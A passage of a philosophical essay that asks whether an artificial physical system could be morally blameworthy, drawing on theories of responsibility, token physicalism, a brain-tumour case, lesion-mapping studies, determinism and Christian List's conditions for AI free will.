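# Whether Artificial Physical Systems Can Be Morally Responsible

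## What blameworthiness requires and what token physicalism says

A person is blameworthy when it would be fitting to blame them for something they did. Ordinary adults are blameworthy fairly often, while toddlers and cats never are. Moral philosophers have long asked what explains this difference, and since the early 2000s they have also asked the question about machines. In 2004 Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning machine causes harm and no human had enough control over it to be responsible for the result. One way to close such a gap would be to blame the machine. Most people find this suggestion odd, but it is hard to explain why.

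The underlying question is whether an artificial system could be blameworthy at all. An artificial system here means a physical system whose organisation somebody deliberately produced, whatever its material. A robot is one, and so would be a brain that somebody grew cell by cell to a plan. On a widely held view, all human mental states and acts are physical states or events. If so, some physical systems are already blameworthy. Whether it follows that an artificial one could be depends on what blameworthiness requires and on how much the view about human minds commits its holders to.

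### Stepping on a foot

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) describes two people who step on your foot. Abegail does it because somebody pushed her, and Babila does it because she wants to hurt you. The pain is the same, but you would think only Babila cruel and disapprove only of what she did. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), the lecture behind most recent work on responsibility, makes the same point with a trodden hand. His example includes someone who treads on it in contemptuous disregard of its owner. People resent him even if he doesn't want to hurt anyone, because his act expresses how little the other person matters to him. Philosophers now use "quality of will" to mean the regard or disregard for others that an agent's act expresses.

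Calling Babila cruel because of what she did treats her as responsible in the sense of attributability, which means that her act shows something morally relevant about her. On Altehenger and colleagues' account, this kind of blame consists of a negative moral judgement and disapproval, and does not require anger. Resenting her or insisting on an apology goes further, because it presupposes accountability, the sense of responsibility in which others may fittingly resent an agent, demand amends from her or sanction her. A still stronger claim is that Babila has basic desert of blame or punishment, which means that she deserves it just for having knowingly done wrong, even if it does nobody any good. Some philosophers also distinguish answerability, an obligation to explain and justify what one did.

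Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert hold that attributability is the only kind of responsibility, while Gary Watson and David Shoemaker think an agent can be blameworthy in that sense and no other. Altehenger and colleagues take the second view, which seems the better one. A person can find Babila cruel and consistently deny that she deserves punishment, perhaps because he thinks nobody ever does. The distinction matters little in Babila's case, since she is presumably blameworthy in every sense in which anyone is, but it matters a good deal for a machine, whose conduct might show ruthlessness even if nobody could fittingly resent or punish it.

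Blame can be useful without being fitting. Altehenger and colleagues list among its uses registering a protest, signaling commitment to a norm, and starting a conversation about what happened. They grant the objection that these uses could justify blaming a machine whether or not it is blameworthy. But blaming a target that is not blameworthy is still a mistake about the target, just as it is a mistake to be amused by a joke that is not funny. The question about artificial systems is whether blaming them would be a mistake of that kind, and the usefulness of blaming them does not settle it.

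### Control and awareness

Abegail has an excuse. Strawson divided the pleas that soften resentment into two groups. The first, which philosophers now call excuses, includes "He was pushed" and "He didn't know." Abegail's excuse shows that she isn't responsible for this, but she is still a responsible adult in general. The second group, exemptions, includes "He's only a child." An exemption is a reason to stop treating the agent as someone to resent at all, temporarily or permanently. Strawson thought that people then take what he called the objective attitude, in which they see the other as something to manage, treat or train. He observed that a person who takes this attitude can fight with somebody but cannot quarrel with him.

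Strawson was writing about people, but engineers also take the objective attitude to a faulty machine when they retrain it. The dispute about artificial systems is therefore mainly about exemption. A robot could have an excuse for a particular act only if robots like it were not already exempt.

Most theories of responsibility impose two conditions, and the two excuses just quoted apply when one or the other is not met. The control condition requires that the act was sufficiently up to the agent, and Abegail does not meet it. The epistemic condition requires that the agent was suitably aware of the act, its moral character, its consequences and an alternative. Someone who steps on a foot hidden under a coat does not meet the epistemic condition, unless he should have looked.

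The most popular account of control explains it as reasons-responsiveness. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Reasons-responsiveness has two parts: receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. A person on a riverbank who hears shouting and believes that somebody needs help is receptive to a reason. If she can then act on that reason, by jumping in or phoning for help, she is also reactive. Neither requires deliberation, since people dodge a frisbee or jump in after a drowning child without stopping to think.

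We can test for these abilities by asking whether the agent would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. Suppose that a police officer had been watching, or that the foot had belonged to Babila's own daughter. If Babila would then have seen a reason not to step on it, and refrained, she had control when she stepped on yours. Abegail lacked that control because her foot would have come down whatever the reasons were. Fischer and Ravizza require more receptivity to reasons than reactivity to them. The agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, but she need only act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in some possible situation. A stricter reactivity requirement would excuse every weak-willed person. Their account is compatibilist, meaning that it allows for responsibility even if earlier causes determine every act. Critics such as Derk Pereboom grant that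 people could be reasons-responsive in a determined world but deny that this is enough for basic desert.

Receptivity, as defined, does not require a special organ that detects moral facts. People recognise apples through visual detectors for simple features such as colour. They recognise that someone needs help in a similarly indirect way, by noticing waving and shouting. A camera and a classifier can detect waving and shouting too. It is a further question whether a system that detects them thereby recognises a reason, or only a pattern that usually accompanies one.

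The epistemic condition is less demanding in some respects than it sounds. The agent need not foresee exactly who will be harmed, as long as she is aware of a significant risk to others. She needs to be aware of only one permissible alternative, and she need not be thinking about any of this at the time. A driver who daydreams on the way home is still aware of the other cars in the relevant sense, because the information guides what she does and she could recall it without effort.

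But she must be aware of the act under a description that makes it intentional. Someone who knows only that his finger is bending does not know that he is firing a gun. She must also be aware of the act as something she herself is doing. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a man asked why he is ringing a bell exclaims that he had no idea he was ringing it, so he was not ringing it intentionally. Many philosophers assume that thinking about oneself as oneself requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is something it is like to be in that state. Others require only access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and action. Philosophers have no agreed theory of first-person thought that would settle the question. Much of the resistance to blaming machines may come from this requirement of first-person awareness.

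### Being responsible and holding responsible

So far blame has appeared as a response to facts about the agent. Blame is fitting because Babila had certain capacities and used them badly. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that philosophers disagree about this order of explanation, and that in much of the recent debate about machines they repeat the disagreement without noticing it. On a response-independent theory, being responsible comes first, and attitudes such as resentment are at best a fairly good guide to who is responsible. On a response-dependent theory, holding responsible comes first, and responsibility consists in those attitudes. Oimann and Tollon credit Strawson with reversing the older order.

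Young children would not become morally responsible if most people began to hold them responsible, which is awkward for the reversal. A response-independent theorist can explain this by saying that the children lack the capacities. A response-dependent theorist cannot begin from capacities. Oimann and Tollon report that the usual reply is that an attitude has to be fitting as well as common. This is reasonable, but something then has to determine when resentment is fitting, and it is hard to see what could do so except features of the agent being resented. Strawson's own list of exemptions also suggests this, since "morally undeveloped" describes the child rather than anybody's feelings about the child.

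The order of explanation affects what counts as evidence. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, approaches machines through the practices by which people hold one another responsible, without first trying to show that a machine is an agent in the full human sense. Oimann and Tollon also mention empirical research in which people tended to attribute moral responsibility to nonhuman agents. Such findings may help a response-dependent theorist show how far responsibility extends, but a response-independent theorist will take them only as evidence of what people believe, which may be wrong. Response-dependence could also count against machines, since an artificial system with every human capacity might still not be responsible simply because nobody ever came to resent it.

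Philosophers disagree about how far Strawson's argument can vindicate the practice of blame. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Pamela Hieronymi's book on the lecture, sets out two common readings. On the first, human beings are psychologically unable to give up all resentment and similar attitudes. On the second, nobody can support or challenge a whole practice by using notions that the practice itself constitutes. Strawson twice accuses his opponent of a kind of contradiction, and Hieronymi objects that neither reading would lead anyone to expect this. The choice of reading matters if someone doubts that human beings are ever really blameworthy. Being unable to stop blaming people does not show that blame is ever fitting, whereas the conceptual point, if sound, leaves the doubter with no standpoint from which to raise the doubt.

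### Physical tokens and physical types

The agent's capacities matter on either theory, even if only because they make resentment fitting. Calling those capacities physical can mean any of several claims, some stronger than others.

The string "1 1 2", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, contains two types of numeral and three tokens. Likewise, if two people both believe that it is raining, there are two token beliefs of one type. Token physicalism is the view that every particular mental state or event is a particular physical state or event. On this view, the wish to hurt you that Babila had this afternoon is identical with something that went on in her body this afternoon. Davidson defended a view of this kind in *Mental Events* (1970). He held that events are dated individuals that people can describe in more than one way, so the eruption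 of Vesuvius in AD 79 was the same event as the cause of the destruction of Pompeii. He argued, roughly, that mental events cause physical ones, that strict laws cover all causes and effects, and that there are no strict laws about the mental as such. A mental event that causes anything must therefore also have a physical description under which some strict law applies to it.

Type physicalism is the stronger view that each kind of mental state is a kind of physical state. The standard example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, showed that type physicalism entails token physicalism, but not the reverse. If every mental kind is a physical kind, each instance of it is a physical event. But each instance could be a physical event without the instances sharing a physical kind. Fodor compared this to money. Every payment is a physical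 event, but payments can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque, and no kind recognised by physics makes them all payments.

This pattern, in which systems built of different materials or in different ways have the same capacity, is called multiple realisation. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives memory as an example. Humans remember using the hippocampus and bees using structures called mushroom bodies, and people might one day remember using silicon implants. He treats the thesis as an empirical one, and some of the evidence for it now looks weaker than it once did. In one famous experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent. Sceptics replied that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive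 anatomy of visual cortex. If so, the ferrets did not have quite the same capacity as ordinary ones, and the way they realised it was not very different.

Supervenience is the claim that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates this with David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ somewhere in their dots.

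The physical difference may lie outside the thing itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that the shapes on a dollar bill depend only on the ink, but whether it is a dollar also depends on who printed it and where. A perfect counterfeit therefore has the right shapes but isn't a dollar. Wishes and beliefs may depend only on what is inside the agent, as the shapes depend only on the ink, or they may depend partly on the agent's history or surroundings, as being a dollar does. Blameworthiness may also depend on more than what is inside the agent if, as some philosophers hold, it requires the right kind of history.

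### What token physicalism leaves open

People often speak as if anyone who accepts that minds are physical must accept supervenience and multiple realisation too. Token physicalism entails neither.

Token physicalism does not entail supervenience. Suppose two people are alike atom for atom and the same kind of brain event occurs in both, but the event is a wish to hurt somebody in one person and not a wish at all in the other. Every mental event in this example is a physical event, so token physicalism holds, but supervenience fails because the two people differ mentally without differing physically. The example may well be false of the actual world, but it is consistent with token physicalism. Property dualists think that people are physical things with some psychological properties wholly distinct from any physical property, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their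 position entails token physicalism. Francescotti likewise warns that for physicalism to be true, it is not enough that mental events are nothing more than physical events.

Davidson endorsed supervenience, but in *Mental Events* he described it only as "consistent with" his position, anomalous monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, he never argued for supervenience, although he sometimes wrote as if it followed. The version he settled on is also weak. It holds within the actual world, but allows that under different laws of nature the same physical properties could have gone with different mental properties or with none. This weakness may be less damaging than it looks for the question about artificial systems. An exact duplicate of Babila would be built in the world where Babila lives, and even weak supervenience rules out two things in the same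 world being physically alike but mentally different. However, someone who accepts only token physicalism is not committed even to weak supervenience.

Token physicalism does not entail multiple realisation. Type physicalism is a consistent position that entails token physicalism but, as philosophers usually understand it, rules out multiple realisation, because it ties each mental kind to a single physical kind. Fodor believed in multiple realisation for reasons separate from token physicalism. Psychologists had found only the crudest correspondences between types of mental state and types of neural state, and he thought it increasingly likely that automata could satisfy psychological descriptions but no neurological ones.

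Lewis and, later, Jaegwon Kim offered a compromise that keeps some of type physicalism. Physicists accept that temperature in a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, while temperature in a solid or a plasma is something else. Pain could similarly be one physical kind in humans and another in molluscs. A machine might then have a kind of pain, or of control, that is identical with some electronic state in machines like it. The compromise allows for this but gives no reason to think that any machine has such pain or control.

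### The argument

The materials are now in place for the argument that tempts people to move from human blameworthiness to artificial blameworthiness.

1. Some human beings are blameworthy for some of what they do.
2. Each exercise of the capacities that this requires is a physical event.
3. Evolution produced those capacities without a designer.
4. Somebody could make a system with the same physical organisation artificially.
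5. Being made does not take away the capacities or the blameworthiness.

Therefore an artificial blameworthy system is possible. To reach the conclusion that a computer could be such a system, the argument needs one more premise:

6. The capacities depend on how a system is organised and not on its material.

"Possible" here means that the laws of nature allow it. Nothing follows about whether anyone will ever do it, or has done it already.

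"Blameworthy" must have the same sense throughout the argument. An argument that starts from attributability cannot conclude that a robot deserves punishment. Someone who agrees with Pereboom will reject premise 1 in the sense of basic desert, and the argument then gives no support to the claim that artificial systems can deserve punishment. But in that case Babila does not deserve punishment either, so the artificial system is no different from Babila in this respect.

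Premise 2 is token physicalism, restricted to the capacities that matter for responsibility. It is weaker than one might expect, because token physicalism does not entail supervenience. Premise 2 is consistent with a copy that matches a person's physical organisation exactly but lacks the wish, the awareness or the control. Premise 5 has to exclude this possibility, so its defender needs supervenience or something like it. She also has to reply to anyone who thinks that a maker's intentions, or the lack of a childhood, would undermine the responsibility of a system that had all the required capacities.

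Premise 3 is not strictly necessary for the conclusion. It is included because people sometimes suspect that responsibility could never arise from processes that have no aim, and the human case seems to show that it can. But an example of responsibility arising without a plan does not show that it can be produced deliberately, so premise 4 needs separate support.

The phrase "same physical organisation" in premise 4 is also ambiguous. If it means a living brain assembled from neurons in a human pattern, even a strict type physicalist can agree that the brain would have human mental states, because it would contain the right physical kinds. If it means a pattern that silicon could share, premise 4 already includes the claim that premise 6 is meant to add. A philosopher can therefore consistently accept that an artificial brain could be blameworthy and deny that a computer could be.

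The argument's main gap is that every blameworthy agent so far has been physical, but this doesn't show that anything without a living brain could be blameworthy. Everything that has ever digested a meal is physical too, and bricks still can't digest. A type physicalist might hold that control and awareness are particular kinds of neural activity, found in nothing else. A property dualist might hold that the laws linking mind to matter apply only to living tissue. Others would say that awareness of one's own acts needs phenomenal consciousness, and that only organisms have it. None of them has to deny that Babila's wish to hurt you was a physical event. To answer them, a defender of premise 6 needs evidence that the capacities in the control and epistemic conditions can occur in another material. Bees that remember without a hippocampus provide at most a small part of that evidence.

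## A man whose conduct changed with a brain tumour

In 2000 a schoolteacher in Virginia began collecting sex magazines and visiting pornographic websites, and much of the material showed children and adolescents. He was about forty, and for most of his life he had had no abnormal urges that he could remember. When he made advances to his young stepdaughter, his wife called the police, and a court convicted him. He entered a twelve-step programme for sexual addiction but failed it because he could not stop asking for sexual favours.

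The day before his sentencing he walked into an emergency room with a headache. CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* reports that he was thinking about suicide, talked of raping his landlady and propositioned the nurses. A scan showed a tumour the size of an egg pressing on his right frontal lobe, in the orbitofrontal region above the eyes. Surgeons removed it within days and the behaviour faded. The judge let him complete another programme, and he eventually moved back in with his wife and stepdaughter. About a year later the tumour partly grew back and he started collecting pornography again. After a second operation, the urges subsided again. The neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published the case in 2003.

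Premise 2 is that each exercise of the capacities required for blameworthiness is a physical event. The schoolteacher's case seems to support it, since a tumour changed what he wanted or what he could resist. But many people who hear the story also conclude that he was not to blame, and some extend the doubt to people in general. A psychiatrist interviewed by CBS News asked whether people have less free will than they think if their actions depend on how well their brains are working. If that worry is sound, premise 2 undermines premise 1.

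### What the tumour did to him

A single patient is usually weak evidence, but this case is stronger because the urges appeared with the tumour, disappeared when it was removed, returned when it grew back and then disappeared again. Fear after the arrest and the operation might explain why the man's behaviour improved, but not why he relapsed when the tumour regrew.

It is less clear how the tumour had its effect. Burns thought it might have released urges the man already had, but said that nobody knew. Most patients who begin to approach children after brain damage are disinhibited in other ways too, which suggests a loss of restraint more than a new desire. Swerdlow said the man knew that what he was doing was wrong, so the man seems to have met much of the epistemic condition. If he had an excuse, it was that he did not fully meet the control condition. He could recognise the reasons to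 stop but could not, or did not, act on them, and he said that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else.

A weak-willed man with a healthy brain might have said the same. Fischer and Ravizza's standard for reactivity is so low that the schoolteacher may have met it. He propositioned nurses on the eve of a prison sentence, so even strong reasons evidently did little to restrain him. But CBS News describes his advances to his stepdaughter as subtle, which may mean that he still considered the risk of getting caught. A theorist who requires more reactivity than Fischer and Ravizza do would excuse him more readily.

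The answer may also differ between senses of blameworthiness. If the tumour released desires he had suppressed for decades, his acts may have shown something about him. He could then be blameworthy in the attributability sense, even if nobody could fittingly demand more restraint from him. It is harder to call him blameworthy in that sense if the tumour produced the desires.

### Seventeen patients and a dispute about maps

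Crime that begins after brain damage is rare, so researchers collect cases from the medical literature. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, found 17 patients whose crimes were clearly linked in time to a lesion (a patch of damaged brain). Fifteen had no record of crime before the lesion, and two stopped offending after doctors treated it. Twelve had committed violent crimes. The lesions were in different places, and at least seven were entirely outside the orbitofrontal region and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

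Darby and colleagues therefore asked whether the scattered sites had connections in common. They traced each lesion onto a standard brain, then searched scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest for regions whose activity rose and fell with activity at the lesion site, or moved the opposite way. Then they overlaid the 17 resulting maps. All 17 sites had positive connections to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes, a pattern not shared by 63 lesions that had caused other syndromes. The sites were also connected to regions that are active when healthy people make moral decisions, weigh up values or think about other minds. They were not connected in this way to regions associated with empathy or with cognitive control (roughly, the ability to override an impulse), which is surprising if the schoolteacher's trouble was simply a failure of self-control.

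Another 23 cases with uncertain timing gave nearly the same map. However, the study did not test the patients' moral judgement or measure their brain activity, so it does not show that their moral decision-making was abnormal. The Science Media Centre, which gathers scientists' comments for journalists, also published the objection that doctors tend to write up such cases only when they find a link with a lesion. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* applied the same method to a group of patients that included the schoolteacher, and 95% of the lesions fell within one network.

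The method is now in dispute. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, reduced it to a short formula. The map for a group of patients is just the sum of m × C over all of them, where C is a table of how strongly each brain region's activity correlates with every other's in healthy people, and m marks the regions that one patient's lesion damaged. Every lesion picks rows from the same table, and the sums of enough rows look much alike whichever rows are picked. When van den Heuvel and colleagues moved the lesions behind one published map to random places a thousand times, the new maps typically correlated with the original at 0.75 or 0.84, depending on how they shuffled the lesions.

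In *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Askham (2026) reports the reply of Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who use the method. They say that comparing the lesions with ones that cause other symptoms deals with the overlap. Darby and colleagues, including Fox, made such a comparison, though with only 63 lesions. Van den Heuvel denies that extra tests can repair a method that draws every network from a single table. František Váša, a neuroscientist on neither side, thinks the truth is somewhere in between, because the critique did not show that the maps contain nothing specific to a condition.

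Later studies help less than one might expect from their number. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 lesions associated with new aggression and found two networks, one of which contained 25 patients with reported criminal behaviour. But 29 of the 61 patients had already appeared in an earlier study of lesions and crime, and the paper used the disputed method. A 2025 study of white matter, described by one of its researchers in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* (Filley, 2026), provides stronger evidence. It compared 17 patients who became criminals after brain damage with more than 700 whose damage had other effects. The 17 more often had damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, to the orbitofrontal cortex. The objection about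 adding up rows does not apply to part of this analysis, which, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain Injury Could Explain Sudden Criminal Behavior*, simply checked whether the lesions crossed that bundle.

Brain damage does not automatically lead to crime. Darby and colleagues cite rates of violence or crime of about 9% after traumatic brain injury and 14% after frontal lobe injury. Studies of frontotemporal dementia report rates of up to 57%, but these include shoplifting and traffic offences.

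### Dependence without identity

The case and the lesion studies together make it very likely that the capacities in the control condition depend on how the brain is organised. The whole argument would be in trouble if a person's self-restraint could survive any brain damage. But premise 2 is that exercises of these capacities *are* physical events, and dependence does not establish identity. Damaging a radio distorts the music, even though the orchestra is not inside it. A dualist who thinks the mind uses the brain as an instrument would also expect brain damage to impair these capacities. A property dualist expects the same results as a type physicalist. Support for identity has to come from elsewhere, such as Davidson's argument about causes and laws.

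The 2018 results also do not settle whether patients like the schoolteacher are responsible, as Fox told SciTechDaily. The tumour was a physical cause of what he did, but on a physicalist view an ordinary thief's healthy brain also contains physical causes of theft. If the tumour excused the schoolteacher, it did so by damaging his control, and someone whose control is intact does not have that excuse.

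### Whether the intention did anything

That reply assumes that in the healthy case the person's intention helps cause the action. Jaegwon Kim developed an argument that threatens this assumption, most fully in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Applied to Babila, it starts from five claims that all look plausible.

1. Babila's intention to hurt you caused her foot to come down.
2. If a physical event has a cause at some time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
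3. Mental properties, such as intending to hurt someone, are not identical with physical properties.
4. An effect does not have two distinct sufficient causes at once, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two assassins' bullets arrive together.
5. Ordinary acts are not like the two bullets.

Claim 2 implies that the movement of Babila's foot had a sufficient physical cause, such as a pattern of firing neurons, N. Claim 3 implies that her intention to hurt you is distinct from the physical properties of N. Claims 4 and 5 then imply that her intention did not cause the movement, so claim 1 is false. If so, Babila seems to have no more control than Abegail.

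A token physicalist would answer that the intention and N are the same event, so there aren't two competing causes. But Kim's challenge remains in another form, because an event has many properties and not all of them affect what it causes. In an example from Fred Dretske, a soprano's high notes can shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings has nothing to do with the shattering. Babila's neural event might likewise have moved her foot because of its electrical properties, while the fact that it was an intention to hurt you made no difference.

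Christian List and Peter Menzies argued in 2009 that a cause, in the sense that matters here, is whatever makes the difference to an effect. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, restates this as two counterfactuals. The person would not perform the act without the mental state, and would still perform it with that state in other similar circumstances. His example is a committee member who raises an arm because she intends to vote "yes".

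Babila's intention to hurt you made the difference to whether she stepped on your foot. She would have left your foot alone if she had not intended to hurt you, and she would still have stepped on it if she had had that intention while standing an inch further left or with slightly different neurons firing. The exact neural pattern N was enough for the movement but did not make the difference to it. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, N would not have occurred, but Babila would have had the same intention through a nearly identical pattern and would still have stepped on you.

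A defender of Kim can pick a less specific physical property, one shared by every pattern that would have amounted to that intention in a human brain. This property passes both tests as well as the intention does. But it is then a good candidate for being the intention, at least in humans, as Kim's own compromise about multiple realisation allows. On that view, Babila's intention did have effects. Another opponent may object that a real cause must produce its effect, and that counterfactuals only describe patterns. That may be right, but reasons-responsiveness already consists of facts about what the agent would have done if things had been different. Responsibility seems to require that the intention made a difference at least as much as it requires that the intention produced the action.

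The difference-making account also makes sense of the schoolteacher's case. List observes that giving people information and motives usually influences them more effectively than acting directly on their brains. The schoolteacher was an exception before the operation. A treatment programme and the prospect of prison did not change his conduct, but surgery did. That is some evidence that his judgement about what he ought to do had stopped making the difference to how he acted.

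The dispute gives no reason to treat brains and computers differently. If physical causes in the brain prevented human intentions from affecting behaviour, physical causes in a computer would do the same to a program's goals, and the replies to Kim work equally well for both.

### Determinism

A system can be physical without being deterministic, and an immaterial soul could run like clockwork, so determinism is a separate worry. Peter van Inwagen gave the standard argument that it rules out free will, the consequence argument, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Let H describe the whole world at some moment before anyone was born, let L be the laws of nature, and let P be the truth that Babila stepped on your foot. Write □p for "it is necessary that p", and Np for "p is true and nobody ever had any choice about it". One rule says that nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. A transfer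 rule, Beta, says that Np and N(p → q) together yield Nq. Then, if determinism is true:

1. □((H and L) → P), which is what determinism says.
2. □(H → (L → P)), by logic.
3. N(H → (L → P)), because nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
4. NH, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, from 5 and 6 by Beta.

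So Babila never had any choice about stepping on your foot.

Compatibilists have attacked almost every line of the argument. David Lewis agreed that nobody can break a law of nature, but thought that Babila could have acted differently, and that if she had, the laws would have been slightly different. On his view, the argument confuses this ability with the ability to break a law. Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Beta in 1996. Suppose nobody tosses a certain coin. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, since nobody could have made it land heads, and the same goes for tails. With the rule about necessary truths, Beta implies that nobody had a choice about its landing neither way. But anybody could have tossed it, so this is false. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and rebuilt the argument with a stronger notion of having no choice.

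Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1969 that responsibility does not require alternatives. Imagine that Babila intends to step on your foot, and that a neurosurgeon has put a device in her head that will make her do it if she shows any sign of relenting. She shows none, so the device stays idle. She could not have avoided stepping on you, yet she seems just as cruel as she would without the device. Fischer and Ravizza's account relies on cases like this, because the way Babila actually made up her mind can respond to reasons even if the device would have blocked any other outcome.

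List is a compatibilist who thinks agents can have alternatives even if physical laws fix what happens. He distinguishes what is possible given a system's exact physical state from what is possible given its state as an agent. Suppose that two exact brain states, a and b, are both ways of being undecided about stepping on a foot, and that by the laws of nature a leads to stepping and b to refraining. Only one outcome is possible given the exact brain state, but both are possible given only that the agent is undecided. List thinks that "could have done otherwise" concerns the agent's state, because explanations of choices work at that level. An incompatibilist will object that Babila was in fact in state a, and that a less exact description only hides the fact that the outcome was fixed. List's alternatives seem enough for explaining conduct, but it is much less obvious that they are enough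 for someone to deserve to suffer.

Nearly 60% of the philosophers in a survey that List cites called themselves compatibilists. Libertarians, who think that free will exists and requires indeterminism, can still be physicalists. Robert Kane describes a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She is trying both to stop and to go on, and Kane supposes that this conflict creates indeterminacy in her neural networks. Whichever she does, she will have been trying to do it and will have had reasons for it. Mark Balaguer also treats such torn decisions as neural events and argues that it is an open scientific question whether they are undetermined in the right way. The standing objection is that the outcome would be a matter of luck. If everything about the woman was the same up to the moment of choice, it is hard to see how the difference between helping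 and walking on was up to her.

On these views, an ordinary deterministic program would lack free will, even if it used random numbers generated by a formula. Engineers could connect the program to a source of quantum noise, but the noise would have to enter where the system was torn between reasons of its own. That condition is hard to meet, but it does not require the system to be made of cells.

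Pereboom rejects both positions. He argues that determinism would leave us no more deserving of blame than victims of covert manipulation, and that indeterminism of Kane's kind would leave it to chance which effort prevails. An agent who caused her choices without being caused to might deserve blame, but he thinks our best physical theories give us reason to doubt that such agents exist. If he is right, premise 1 fails for everyone in the sense of basic desert, though it may still hold in the sense of attributability. Pereboom still allows moral protest and measures to protect people from wrongdoers.

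### A physical agent and a moral status

Suppose a neuroscientist could describe every physical event in Babila's body that afternoon. The description might include her intention, under an unfamiliar name, but it would not yet show that resenting her is fitting. Token physicalism is a claim about an agent's states and acts, not about a normative status such as blameworthiness.

Moral non-naturalists, who follow G. E. Moore in holding that moral properties are not identical with any natural ones, can therefore accept premise 2. Russ Shafer-Landau modelled his non-naturalism on non-reductive views of the mind. A non-naturalist can agree that Babila's intention was a neural event and add that it made her blameworthy, which is a further fact not found in any physical science. Similarly, someone could describe every movement of pen and paper at the signing of a contract without saying who owes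 what to whom. Isaiah Kletenik, lead author of the white-matter study, made a related point when he told Neuroscience News that science does not define causality the way the law defines culpability.

Non-naturalism does not by itself imply that only humans can be blameworthy. Most non-naturalists accept that two agents cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If a machine and a human both do wrong and only the human is blameworthy, some non-moral difference between them must explain why, and anyone who makes this claim has to identify that difference.

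### List's conditions for a machine

One popular reason for denying that a computer could have free will is that it is only a mechanism. List replies, drawing on Daniel Dennett, that a human being consists of roughly a hundred trillion mindless cells, with no extra ingredient. If being built entirely from mindless parts ruled out free will, no human would have it. Anyone who thinks humans have free will therefore needs another reason for denying it to a machine.

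List proposes to judge humans and machines by the same conditions. A system has free will if and only if it has:

- intentional agency, the capacity to pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action that it could take;
- causal control, meaning that its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

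List decides whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as an agent that does. He treats the usefulness of such explanations only as evidence of agency, as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, whereas Dennett sometimes treated it as what makes something an agent. A thermostat fails the test because we can explain its behaviour well without saying that it wants the room to be warmer. A system can meet the conditions even if its behaviour is predictable. List's friends know that he will order a drink without alcohol, but he still chooses it.

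List says that a chess computer fails as well, because we could describe it as a rule that takes each position on the board to the next. But every deterministic system can be described that way. For a strong modern chess program, nobody could use such a description to explain a particular move, and a player who wants to know why the program gave up a rook will do better to ask what it was aiming at. List says that complex AI systems qualify when non-intentional explanations become practically infeasible, and by that standard the chess program is a better candidate than he allows. It is also a little odd that a system's free will should seem to depend on how skilled people are at explaining it, even if their explanations are only evidence. He does accept that judgements of free will come in degrees, which makes this less of a problem.

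Critics raise a different doubt about language models, that they produce statistically likely text without any stable beliefs behind it. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's reply that beliefs might be useful for predicting text, so training for prediction could produce them as a by-product. Whether a given model has beliefs is then largely an empirical question. List does not claim to settle whether any current system has free will.

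A system that met all of List's conditions for free will might still not be blameworthy. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will but does not hold them morally responsible, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. He also treats consciousness as separate from free will, so a system could in principle choose freely without experiencing anything. Philosophers who think awareness of one's own acts requires experience will say that such a system fails the epistemic condition for responsibility.

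His reply to the complaint about mechanism refutes the claim that mindless parts can never add up to a free agent, but it does not address a type physicalist who says that only neurons can.

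## The evolution of blameworthy agents in the human line

Nobody designed the first human beings, and if premise 1 is true, some of their descendants are blameworthy. Premise 3 is that evolution produced the capacities that made this possible. Few philosophers would dispute premise 3, but it leaves open how those capacities arose and whether the fact that they arose once bears on our chances of producing them on purpose.

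### Choice before there were people

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so on average it drifts towards the food. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell starts with cells like this one in *Free Agents* (2023), his history of how living things came to act for themselves. The bacterium's movements already depend on information about its surroundings, which helped its ancestors survive, but it doesn't make choices. Mitchell then traces the evolution of nervous systems, up to animals that can predict the results of several actions and choose one based on their own goals.

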